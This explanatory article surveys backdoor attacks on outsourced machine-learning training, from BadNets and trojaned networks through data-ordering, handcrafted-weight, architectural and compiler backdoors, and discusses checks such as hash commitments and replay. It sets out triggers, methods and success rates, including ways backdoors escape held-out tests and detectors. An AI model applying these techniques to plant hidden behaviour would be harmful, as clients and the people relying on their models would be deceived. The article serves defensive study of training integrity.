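# Outsourced model training and the risk of a backdoored result

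## What a client hands over when it outsources training

In outsourced model training, a client pays another party, the trainer, to produce a machine-learning model. The client sends data and instructions, and the trainer runs the computation and returns the finished model, which in the simplest case is a file of numbers. Clients usually outsource because of cost. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes networks that needed weeks of computation on many processors, and reports that two days before that year's deadline for the field's largest conference, the price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon reached its maximum of $144 an hour. More recent papers consider a different kind of client. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an education start-up that wants to adapt a language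 model with 70 billion adjustable numbers to its own teaching material, but has neither the hardware nor, perhaps, the expertise.

The client does not see the training, so a trainer with its own aims can return a model that passes the client's tests and misbehaves only on inputs the trainer has chosen.

### The order and the delivery

For example, a company might need a road-sign classifier, which identifies the type of sign in a photograph. The company has 60,000 correctly labeled photographs. It sends 50,000 to a trainer and keeps 10,000. It specifies the neural network's architecture (the number of layers, their widths, and the simple functions between them) and orders 100,000 training steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000.

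The architecture alone does nothing useful. The network's output for a given photograph depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers by which each layer multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave completely differently, and the company is paying for the weights.

Training finds the network's weights by small corrections. Each training step runs a batch of photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce that error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. The next step does the same with another batch. If each batch held 100 photographs, the company's order would take the network through the whole set 200 times.

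A checkpoint is the saved state of the run after a given step. It holds the weights and the optimiser state, which is the running averages of past corrections that many training methods need to compute the next one. Anyone with the checkpoint from step 37,000, the data and the instructions can resume the run from there. The road-sign order produces 100 checkpoints. ResNet-50, an image classifier that Srivastava and colleagues use in their experiments, has 23 million weights, which take up 92 megabytes at four bytes each. A common optimiser keeps two more numbers per weight, so a full checkpoint takes up about 276 megabytes and all 100 take up nearly 28 gigabytes.

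When the final weights arrive, the company runs its 10,000 reserved photographs through the model and calculates the share it classifies correctly, which is called the held-out accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe a client that accepts the model if this accuracy reaches a target and rejects it otherwise. The target might come from the client's knowledge of the field, from a simpler model that it trained in-house, or from the contract. With a target of 95%, the company accepts the model if it classifies at least 9,500 photographs correctly. The trainer never had these photographs, so it cannot pass by having the network memorise them. This makes the check a good test of whether the model has learned to read road signs.

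### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. In the road-sign case, the trigger could be a small yellow sticker. The model would classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign, but would classify every other photograph as an honestly trained model would. Gu and colleagues built a model much like this in 2017. The company's 10,000 photographs presumably show no such stickers, so its test would not reveal the backdoor.

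The attacker picks a property that some inputs have. The backdoored model should be as accurate as an honestly trained one on inputs without the property. On inputs with it, the model's output differs from the honestly trained model's, and is either one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. The client cannot prevent this by specifying the architecture, because the attacker only has to find suitable weights for it.

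Researchers usually measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a model labels 970 of 1,000 photographs of stickered stop signs as speed limits, the rate is 97%. Papers on auditing use the same term for the share of cheating runs that pass the audit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a scheme for auditing outsourced training, reports an attack success rate of 0% in this second sense, meaning that no cheating run in its tests passed the audit.

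### Instructions that somebody can check

The specification is everything the client fixes in advance. In the exchange Gu and colleagues describe, the client only describes the architecture and supplies the data, then gets weights back. Su and colleagues have the client publish much more: the starting weights, the data, the number of steps, and a training policy detailed enough to determine the order of the batches, the optimiser, the randomness and the number format.

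The extra detail matters because a checker can compare a training run only with the instructions the client gave. If the road-sign company doesn't specify the learning rate (the size of the correction at each step), any rate complies with the order, including one the trainer chose for bad reasons. So the company should also specify the starting weights, the settings and the random choices. Gu and colleagues treat downloading a ready-made model from a public repository as a separate case, and a client that does this may have specified nothing.

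Checking also requires a record that the trainer cannot change without being detected. The standard tool for this is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string. A trainer can therefore commit to a checkpoint by sending the client its hash now and keeping the 276-megabyte file. If somebody later asks for the file, the trainer hands it over, and the client hashes it and compares the result with the original hash. To commit to all 100 checkpoints with one value, the trainer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each checkpoint, then hashing the hashes together in groups, and repeating until a single root hash remains.

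Su and colleagues require the commitments before anyone randomly selects which stretches of the run to examine, since a trainer that knew the selection in advance could tidy up only those stretches.

A commitment ties the trainer to a record, but that record may accurately describe a dishonest run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate checks for the stored data and the computation. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the data, and recomputation checks whether the trainer did the arithmetic honestly.

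### The forms of the service in 2026

The road-sign order is a simple example. Actual services vary in who runs the training code and what the client has at the end.

The client hands over least when it only rents a machine. On Vast.ai, a marketplace for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most training), it picks a machine from the listings, logs in and runs its own training script. It receives whatever the script saves, such as weights, checkpoints and logs. The machine's owner still counts as a trainer, even though the client wrote the code, because the owner can interfere with what runs on the machine. According to Vast.ai's *Security FAQ*, containers, which are sealed-off software environments, keep customers apart from one another. There is no equivalent protection against the owner. Vast.ai concedes that provider security "varies significantly", from certified data centres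 to individual hosts with less formal measures, and advises cautious customers to use only the certified ones.

In a managed training job, the client doesn't have to run the machines itself. Amazon's SageMaker AI sets up the computers, loads the data and executes the client's training code. The code writes the final model to a set folder, and the service copies the contents, as one compressed file, to a storage location the client named when it ordered the job, according to Amazon's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*. The file typically contains the trained weights, a definition of how to run the model and some metadata, according to Amazon's *ModelArtifacts*. Of the current services, this is the closest to the road-sign order, because the client receives the weights and can do what it likes with them.

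In hosted fine-tuning, by contrast, the provider trains an existing model further and keeps the resulting model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes one such procedure. The client uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500), chooses a Gemini model as the base, and may set the number of passes over the data, the size of the added set of trainable weights, and a multiplier on the learning rate. The job request has no field for a random seed or the batch order. The client gets back a model name and an endpoint, an address for sending queries.

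Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* defines a checkpoint as a snapshot of the model's state during tuning, but the service makes each one available as an additional endpoint. The client can query the partly trained model but cannot resume training from it, because that would require the weights. Jin and colleagues give GPT and Gemini as examples of models whose owners keep the parameters confidential. They also warn that a provider that trained the model faithfully may still misbehave when answering queries, a risk the road-sign company does not face. A hosted client therefore has to ask whether the model it tested is the one now replying. Jin and colleagues write that access to the weights makes verification "strictly easier".

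The best-known service of this type is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI lost the option on May 7, 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2, and from January 6, 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job on the self-serve platform. Existing fine-tuned models keep running, but clients own so little of a hosted model that they lose the use of it when OpenAI retires the base model.

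The same product can be managed for some training jobs and hosted for others. When a client uses SageMaker to customise Nova, Amazon's own family of models, the service keeps the trained checkpoint in storage it manages, encrypted under its own keys, and the client can point evaluation jobs at it (AWS, *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs*). In other cases, the same kind of job delivers the file to the client. The difference seems to depend on who owns the starting weights.

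Some markets match jobs to machines the client knows nothing about. SaladCloud rents out idle computers, mostly gaming PCs, and pays their owners for the time. It lists model fine-tuning among the long jobs its customers run. The client specifies the software, the type of GPU and the number of copies, and the service finds the machines. The company states in its *Salad Container Engine Overview* that it has no physical control over them. A machine can drop out at any time, and its replacement starts with an empty disk, so the client has to keep sending checkpoints and results to its own storage and receives only what arrives there. A long run may well pass through several strangers' computers.

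Gensyn is another name in this category that appears often in the research literature. It no longer fits Srivastava and colleagues' description of it as a network of many untrusted GPUs. Gensyn has archived its distributed training products, with a note that no official groups of machines are running. Its current tool for reproducible execution covers inference, the running of a finished model.

### Why this is a stronger opponent than a data poisoner

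Much research on attacks against training assumes that the attacker can only add bad examples to the data, perhaps by planting mislabelled photographs on a website from which the client collects them. Gu and colleagues observe that such an attacker can usually influence a fixed share of the examples, or feed inputs to a model that keeps learning in use, but cannot change the training algorithm. They think this assumption was sensible for models cheap enough that people trained them themselves. In their own work, the attacker runs the whole training process and can change any part of it, as long as the weights fit the architecture the client ordered and the model is as accurate as the client expects.

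The backdoors in *BadNets* came mainly from adding bad examples to the training set, which a data poisoner could also attempt. A client can search its own data for a poisoner's bad examples, because they must be somewhere in it. That search doesn't help against a dishonest trainer, because the 50,000 photographs on the company's disk are unchanged whatever the trainer fed to the network.

A trainer can also test its model before delivering it, which someone who only poisons the training data cannot do, and a client can notice a clumsy attack. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which corrupting 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a target class 99% of the time. They note that any client with a validation set would have noticed the poor performance. The trainer in the road-sign case can discard such a model and try again, and it need not tell the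 company how many attempts it made or what went into the model it delivered.

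## The first demonstrations, 2017 and 2018

Research on backdoors in neural networks started from almost exactly the road-sign company's situation, and *A Survey on Neural Trojans* still introduces the subject with users who outsource training because the hardware is expensive. Gu and colleagues published *BadNets* in 2017, and within about half a year three other groups had published attacks, each with a different assumption about what the attacker could access. Some of these groups wrote "trojan" where Gu and colleagues wrote "backdoor", but the two words mean the same thing here. The term "trojan" is a little older than these experiments. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites a 2013 journal article by Geigel called "Neural network trojan".

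### The client's test as a formula

*BadNets* puts the client's acceptance test into symbols. When the trainer returns weights Θ′ for the network F, the client measures their accuracy A on its held-out set D and accepts the model if

A(F with weights Θ′, on D) ≥ a*

where a* is the target accuracy. Nothing else enters into the decision.

The trigger is a function P that gives 1 for inputs with the attacker's chosen property and 0 for all others. The attacker wants weights that still reach a* on D but produce, for every input x with P(x) = 1, a label l(x) that an honestly trained network would not give. No real attack achieves this for every such input, so the papers report rates.

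To find such weights, the trainer may change anything in the training procedure, and may even write the weights by hand.

The fixed architecture is an obstacle for the attacker. An attacker who could change it could add a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to override the normal answer whenever the trigger is detected. In *BadNets*, the client chooses the architecture, so a single network must both perform the client's task and respond to the trigger. The experiments tested whether it had the capacity to do both.

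### Handwritten digits

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network of a common design, trained without a backdoor, classified 99.5% of them correctly. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in normal images, then used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels there as the trigger.

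The single-pixel attack was run in 90 versions, one for every pairing of a true digit with a wrong one. On clean images, the worst of the 90 networks had an error rate 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, or 17 extra mistakes in a test of 10,000 digits. Some made slightly fewer errors than the honest network. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's digit at most 0.09% of the time. A harder version, the all-to-all attack, moved every triggered digit up by one, so that a 3 became a 4. This network failed to give the attacker's digit on an average of 0.56% of triggered images. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honest network, so a client comparing the two on held-out accuracy would have preferred the backdoored one.

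In some of these runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Their attacker is allowed to do this, but the change would have breached a specification that fixed those settings.

Digits are an easy case, as the team itself says. A bright pixel where no normal image has one is about as clear a signal as a network could get.

### Road signs

The second set of experiments used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The network had to both find and classify the sign in each picture. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and one of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. For each trigger, Gu and colleagues built a network meant to read a stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign. The table gives their results in per cent, with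 accuracy on clean images in the first four columns of figures and the attack success rate in the last.

| Network | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 88.4 | 76.3 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 89.9 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.7 |

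Gu and colleagues call the averages comparable to the honest network's and conclude that all three models would pass validation. That seems fair for the yellow square and the flower. The bomb network is 2.9 points below the honest network, so it would pass if the required accuracy, a*, were 87% but not if it were 88%.

In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs with no sticker fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A client that checked each type of sign separately would have seen this 12-point drop if it knew roughly what an honest model scores on that type. The drop is much less visible in the average. The unweighted mean of that network's accuracy on the three classes is 85.4%, so the published average of 87.1% presumably gives more weight to the more common signs. All three backdoored networks lost accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop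 signs to be mistaken for, but the paper discusses only the averages.

So a per-class check would have caught one of these attacks, the one using the bomb. But the attacker could have delivered the flower network instead, which the check might have missed because its largest loss in any class is 3.6 points.

A separate attack used the yellow square to make the network give any wrong answer, and the network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. As a control, Gu and colleagues ran the network without the backdoor on the same images. It scored 82.0%, against 90.0% on clean ones, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy by about 8 points and the backdoor accounts for the rest of the drop. The backdoored network averaged 86.4% on clean images, a 3.6-point drop that the paper describes as marginal.

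All of these stickers were digital edits. To test the backdoor on a physical object, the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the trigger can work on a real sign photographed outdoors.

Gu and colleagues also examined the road-sign network's last convolutional layer (the final stage that extracts visual features) and found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. They could find these groups because they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it, which a client can't do.

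### Retraining on Swedish signs

Many clients download an existing model and retrain part of it for their own task rather than order a new one. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this retraining. They took the backdoored network for US signs, kept the layers that extract visual features, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs.

The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a US model without the backdoor. On Swedish signs with the trigger stickers, its score fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived retraining in a weaker form, in which the trigger made errors more frequent but no longer produced a particular wrong answer.

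The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an average drop of 25%. Plain retraining gave a drop of about 13 points. To get a larger drop, Gu and colleagues returned to the US network and, before the imagined user downloaded it, amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger. At an amplification of 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, which is 25 points below the honest network on the same images. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. The paper reports this drop as 3%, but its published figures show a drop of 4.4 points from the honest network and 6.6 from the version without amplification. A user with a good idea of what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop.

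In the longer 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues examined how a backdoored model could reach users through two popular sources of ready-made networks. In the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 of the 27 models with a description page on GitHub had no hash listed, so users could not confirm that a downloaded file was the one its author had uploaded. One well-known model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. In Keras, a widely used programming library, a bug in the code for comparing hashes let a download go through even after the team replaced the stored hash with zeros.

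### Other attackers

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, approached the problem from chip design. Their client is an engineer who buys a finished network from a vendor, much as chip designers buy finished circuit blocks. The vendor did all the training, so it has the same power over the weights as the trainer in *BadNets*. Hardware engineers already worried about malicious circuits hidden in bought components, and the paper gives two reasons why tampering is harder to detect in a network. The client has no copy known to be good, which hardware engineers call a "golden chip", because a client that could build one would not need the vendor. Clients also expect a neural network to make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is not in itself a sign of tampering.

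The trigger in *Neural Trojans* is a whole kind of input that the client would not think to test, rather than a mark on an ordinary input. The network classifies handwritten digits, and the trigger is a 4 printed in any computer font. The team trained ten such networks, each to classify the printed 4 as a different digit, and on average they did so 99.2% of the time. (One of the ten was trained to classify it as a 4, which is the correct answer and so not really an attack.) Accuracy on handwriting averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for one network without a backdoor. The reasoning behind the choice of trigger also applies to *BadNets*. If the trigger resembled the client's normal data, ordinary tests would reveal it, and training the network to treat it differently would reduce normal accuracy.

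In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who does not train the model and does not know its architecture or the rest of the training data. The attacker can only add a few examples to the training set, as a dishonest member of a data collection team might. The aim is to make a face recognition system identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as, say, an employee with access to the building. The training data held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Adding around 50 images gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Five were enough for a narrower backdoor that responds only to near-copies of one photograph.

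The attacker's 50 images, in a set of 600,000, were all labeled with one person's name. The average person in the set had only about 470 images, so the attacker was changing a noticeable part of what the network learned about the named person. The 50 images would still be hard to find by hand in a set that large.

Chen and colleagues present their attacker as more realistic than those in the trojan papers, because it is hard to get access to someone else's model and alter it. That is reasonable for an intruder, but a trainer already has access because the client hired it.

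*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) focused on the danger in the exchange of finished models. The conference slides mention that people had downloaded Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, more than 16,000 times in two months, and that nobody had a mechanism for validating such models. In the attack, someone takes an honestly trained network, modifies it and passes it on. According to Sgambati's lecture summary, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Network*, this takes minutes to hours, requires none of the original training data, and worked nearly every time in five applications.

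This attacker could be anyone with access to the client's model file between the last training step and delivery. A perfect check of the training run would not reveal the change, because it was made after training ended. The client would also have to confirm that the weights it received are the ones the run produced, for instance by comparing the file's hash with a commitment to the final checkpoint.

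*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), by two of the *BadNets* researchers and a new co-author, returned to the original *BadNets* scenario. It mainly proposed a way to clean a suspect model, but it also restated the attack. This time the client sends its training settings along with the data and the architecture, but the attacker can ignore them. The added settings make the client no safer than in *BadNets*, because it cannot see whether the trainer followed them.

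*Fine-Pruning* also gives a good reason to prefer this stronger attacker when proposing a defence: a defence tested only against weak attackers may fail against stronger ones. Someone trying to show that a threat is serious should instead assume a weak attacker, because an attack that requires few powers is more alarming.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg rebuilt three of the earlier attacks for their tests. The face recognition backdoor worked 100% of the time, and the model was 97.8% accurate on clean inputs. For the road-sign backdoor, the figures were 99.2% and 85%. The speech backdoor from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* worked only 77% of the time, with 99% accuracy on clean inputs. The three researchers added bad examples to the training data, whereas the original attacker had no access to that data and altered the finished model, so the result is not quite a failed replication.

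### TrojAI and the research that followed

In December 2018 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, asked companies to comment on a proposed programme called TrojAI. According to Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018), the programme would build tools to predict whether somebody had corrupted an AI system through its training. Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI* (2018) explains that training data often comes from huge crowdsourced collections that nobody can clean or monitor, so protecting the data is not a workable defence. IARPA therefore wanted software that could inspect a trained network without human help.

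The example on the programme's web page, IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, closely resembles the one in *BadNets*. Stop signs with yellow squares on them are labelled as speed limits. But the page describes a different attacker, one who can "disrupt the training pipeline" and who, in the example, adds just a few images. This attacker is closer to the insider described by Chen and colleagues than to a company that runs the entire training job. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* treats "backdoor", "Trojan" and "data poisoning" attacks as the same thing.

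The difference may not have mattered much for TrojAI. A tool that examines only the finished network does not depend on who corrupted it or how, so a client that distrusts its trainer could also use it. The programme lasted for years, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Jacobellis and colleagues, 2026) still describes the threat as malicious backdoors hidden in AI models.

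Other defences depend heavily on who the attacker is. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) write that few defences address outsourced training, even though it was one of the first settings where backdoors were described. They say most of the literature assumes an attacker who can modify the dataset but not the training process. Some of the resulting methods look for suspicious clusters or outliers in the training data, which does not help a client that never sees the data its trainer actually used. Others are training algorithms with a mathematical guarantee that a limited amount of bad data cannot do much harm, but the guarantee holds only if the trainer runs the algorithm.

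Jia and colleagues were arguing for their own defence, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But Gu and colleagues had listed similar problems in the 2019 journal version of their paper. The defences available then either required the client to retrain the model, which it had paid to avoid, or assumed that the client already had examples of inputs with the trigger.

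## What the trainer controls and what the client can see

Most of the early backdoors came from bad training examples. But a trainer handles every stage of the job and can interfere at any of them, from loading the photographs to saving the finished file and, in a hosted service, answering the queries. The client needs to know whether its specification can rule out such interference, what trace it leaves in the delivered weights, and what kind of check could detect it.

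The most general check is replay, running part or all of the job again and comparing the results. If the specification fixes everything, an honest run can produce only one set of weights, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. A checker who gets clearly different weights knows that the trainer departed from the specification, but not how. Most other checks take less work but cover only one or two stages.

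### The examples and their order

The road-sign company can put a hash of its 50,000 labelled photographs in the specification to identify the exact examples and labels to use, but the hash does not show which data the trainer loaded. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee who adds backdoored examples to the training set and removes them after training. The only remaining trace would be the model's learned response to the trigger, stored in its weights.

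A trainer can also do harm with examples that are all genuine and correctly labelled. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only how the examples were grouped and when the network saw them. Ordinary training draws its batches at random, so that each batch roughly represents the whole set. The effect of one pass through the data is approximately

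final weights ≈ w − η · Σ gⱼ + η² · Σ Hⱼgₖ

Here w is the starting weights and η is the learning rate. The gradient gⱼ is the direction in which the error on batch j rises fastest, measured at w, and Hⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the batches. The second does, because it runs over every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. A trainer can therefore arrange the batches to make the second sum harmful.

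On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, putting the batches in a bad order lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the photographs into different batches lowered it to roughly the level of guessing. The client would catch both attacks with a held-out test. Reordering whole batches made almost no difference to a classifier of news articles.

The backdoor version is harder to notice. The attacker works out how a batch of triggered images would change the weights, then searches for a batch of ordinary images that would change them in nearly the same way. The network learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. With a trigger like a flag laid over the whole image, the attack succeeded 91% of the time, compared with over 99% when the trigger was in the training data. Accuracy on clean images was about one point lower than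 after normal training.

The 91% is the highest of several results. With a trigger of nine white lines, the rate was at most 34%, compared with about 10% for guessing. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 45% for the attack, which matches the mean over all the triggers, batch sizes and levels of access in the original experiments. An outsourced trainer would have the highest level of access, because it can see the model it is training.

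In the backdoor version, the attacker not only reorders the genuine images but also chooses which ones fill a batch, so some may appear repeatedly and others not at all. A rule that every photograph must appear exactly once per pass would exclude the attack as the team tested it. The road-sign company could also fix the entire order with one random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. Jia and colleagues expect that, in a replay, the update from a specially chosen batch would stand out from the updates from randomly drawn ones.

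### Starting weights, settings and number of steps

The starting weights can also carry an attack, and Shumailov and colleagues list an earlier one that requires no knowledge of the data. A client can prevent such attacks by supplying the starting weights, or a seed that generates them. Training usually involves other random choices, such as how to crop each photograph. The client should choose the seed for these too, because a trainer that controls the randomness may be able to hide a backdoor through that alone.

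Fixing the starting weights is harder when the client fine-tunes a model whose weights are secret. Jin and colleagues propose that the provider publish a hash of the base model before signing any fine-tuning contract, so that it cannot prepare a special base for one client. Without this commitment, the provider could start from a weaker version or switch to a smaller, cheaper model partway through. A client that receives the model file would notice the smaller model because the file would contain too few weights.

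The loss function expresses the network's mistakes as a single number, which training tries to reduce. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) cites an attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that adds a second objective to this function, so that the network learns the backdoor alongside its proper task. The attackers needed access to the training code but not to the data. Clients can specify the loss and the optimiser settings exactly. The optimiser settings also affect how easily a backdoor can be detected. When Jia and colleagues lowered the learning rate on the backdoored examples alone, half of their models passed Neural Cleanse, a program that searches finished models for triggers.

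The number of steps is mostly a question of money. Jin and colleagues imagine a client that pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. The client can't tell from the weights how many steps produced them. The model may be somewhat worse, especially on rare inputs, and the client may blame its own data. A trainer might also run extra steps to insert a backdoor. The company's order for a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would help with both problems, since a checker could start from one checkpoint, run 1,000 steps of the agreed training, and see whether the result matches the next.

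### Editing the finished weights

A trainer can follow the specification exactly and then change the trained model. Hong and colleagues inserted backdoors into normally trained networks by altering the weights directly, without any poisoned training. Many neurons in a network contribute little to its normal answers. The attack makes some of these neurons respond strongly to the trigger and connects them to the answer the attacker wants.

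The attack success rate was at least 96% in every backdoored network, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The edits took a few minutes for the simpler networks and an hour for a large face recogniser. Hong and colleagues needed 50 to 250 sample images, which did not have to come from the training data. In one comparison, direct editing needed 50 samples, while the usual method needed at least 1,000 poisoned examples to reach a similar success rate.

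The edits change the values of some weights, but the team kept the new values within the normal range for each layer, and its statistical analysis found no outliers that would identify an edited network. Comparing the network with the committed final checkpoint would reveal the edit, as it would any change made after training. If the trainer committed to the edited weights instead, the last stretch of the record would not follow from the one before, and replaying that stretch would reveal the mismatch.

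Findings differ somewhat on how durable these edits are. Hong and colleagues trained their edited networks for five more passes over clean data, and the attack success rate fell by at most about 11 percentage points. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, found that a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass. They were retraining a network for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, whereas Hong and colleagues kept to the same task. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' version of the attack was also weaker before retraining. It lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points, and the network still classified about a fifth of the triggered images correctly.

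### An architecture the client did not choose

A client that distrusts the delivered weights could retrain the same network from scratch. This removes any backdoor stored in the weights, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also be part of the architecture. They added a direct connection from the input image to a late layer of the network. A fixed detector on this connection passes on almost nothing for normal images and a very large signal when a small checkerboard appears in the corner. The detector has no trainable weights, so retraining cannot remove it.

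To test this, the team simulated a client that took three backdoored networks, reset all their weights and trained them on a new task, recognising 12 celebrities. This removed the backdoors made with *BadNets* and handcrafted editing. The architectural backdoor still worked, with the checkerboard trigger reducing accuracy about eightfold, to chance. In one set of examples, the network labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that label, because it depends on weights the client trains later. In this form, the backdoor can therefore cause errors but cannot produce a specific one, such as making a network read a stop sign as a speed limit.

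The road-sign company is safe from this attack if it writes the architecture itself and loads the delivered weights into its own copy. A client is exposed if it leaves the design to the trainer or copies a model definition from a public repository. Even then, someone can read the definition and look for a path from input to output that bypasses the trainable layers. Such a path is harder to spot when a program designed the network, because those architectures are often irregular.

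### Conversion and serving

Before a network is used, a program called a compiler often converts it into fast code for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues modified a widely used compiler so that it inserted a backdoor during this step. The trigger worked every time, and the answers on clean inputs did not change. The training data, weights and architecture were clean, so even a complete replay of the training would not have revealed the backdoor. In one converted language model, the backdoor took up about 600 lines in a 12,000-line section of the decompiled code. The team thinks that someone who already knew the attack could find the backdoor, but that detection is not feasible in general. It advises users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled ones.

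A client that converts the model itself with an honest compiler avoids this attack but is exposed to another. Compilers change the order of arithmetic operations to save time, which slightly alters the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of at most about a millionth in ordinary models. They then built models in which these differences activate a backdoor. Across six models and three unmodified compilers, the trigger did nothing before conversion and worked every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the unconverted models. In this case the preparation is in the delivered weights, so replaying the specified training should expose it. The client should also test the converted file, which is the one it will use.

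The export stage may already have caused problems outside the laboratory. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the security company Protect AI has documented models on public sites with hidden branches that somebody added while exporting the models to a standard format.

Jin and colleagues point out that a trainer who also serves the model can send queries to a cheaper model, reuse old answers or alter individual replies. These actions do not change the trained weights, and a training specification does not cover them.

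| What the trainer can change | Can the specification fix it? | Trace in the delivered weights | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and labels | Yes, with a hash of the data | A learned response to the trigger | Replay; sometimes inspection of the weights |
| Order of the examples | Yes, with a rule and a seed | Lower accuracy, or a response to the trigger | Replay; a held-out test if accuracy falls |
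| Starting weights and random choices | Yes, with a file or seed; for a secret base model, a published hash | Usually nothing that identifies the cause | Replay from the agreed start |
| Loss and optimiser settings | Yes, in full | A response to the trigger, possibly a faint one | Replay |
| Number of steps | Yes | Perhaps lower accuracy, but no count of steps | Replay between checkpoints |
| Finished weights | Yes, by requiring the exact output of the run | Changed values that can look normal | Comparison with the committed final checkpoint, and replay of the last stretch |
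| Architecture | Yes, if the client writes it | None, because the backdoor is in the network's definition | Reading the definition |
| Conversion to a deployable file | Only if the order names the compiler and its version | None if the compiler adds the backdoor; prepared values if the trainer exploits an honest compiler | Conversion by the client; replay for prepared weights |
| Serving | No, this needs a separate agreement | None | Checks on the answers themselves |

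### What reaches the client

In practice, the client sees very little of this. Jia and colleagues treat the training as a black box and the returned weights as the client's only reliable evidence of how the model was trained. The client may also have its own test results, a bill and some logs.

If the price depends on the number of examples and passes ordered, the bill will be the same whether or not the trainer did the work. For the missing five-sixths, Jin and colleagues assume that the trainer bills for the full job.

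The trainer writes the training logs, which typically show the error falling step by step, so a dishonest trainer can fill them with the numbers an honest run would have produced. Logs become useful as evidence when they include commitments to checkpoints that somebody can later request and replay.

Test results are evidence the client can gather itself, but their value depends on where the model runs. The road-sign company can test the model on its 10,000 reserved photographs on its own computer, as often as it likes, without the trainer learning what they are. A client whose model runs on the provider's computers has to send its test questions to the provider, so they are no longer secret after the first round. A dishonest provider could recognise them the next time and treat them differently.

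A company that has the model file can also count the weights, examine which neurons respond to an input, load the weights into its own copy of the architecture, choose its own compiler, and compare the file's hash with a commitment. It can give the file and the checkpoints to a third party to replay the training. A client that can only query a hosted model can do none of this, and may not even be able to fix the seed.

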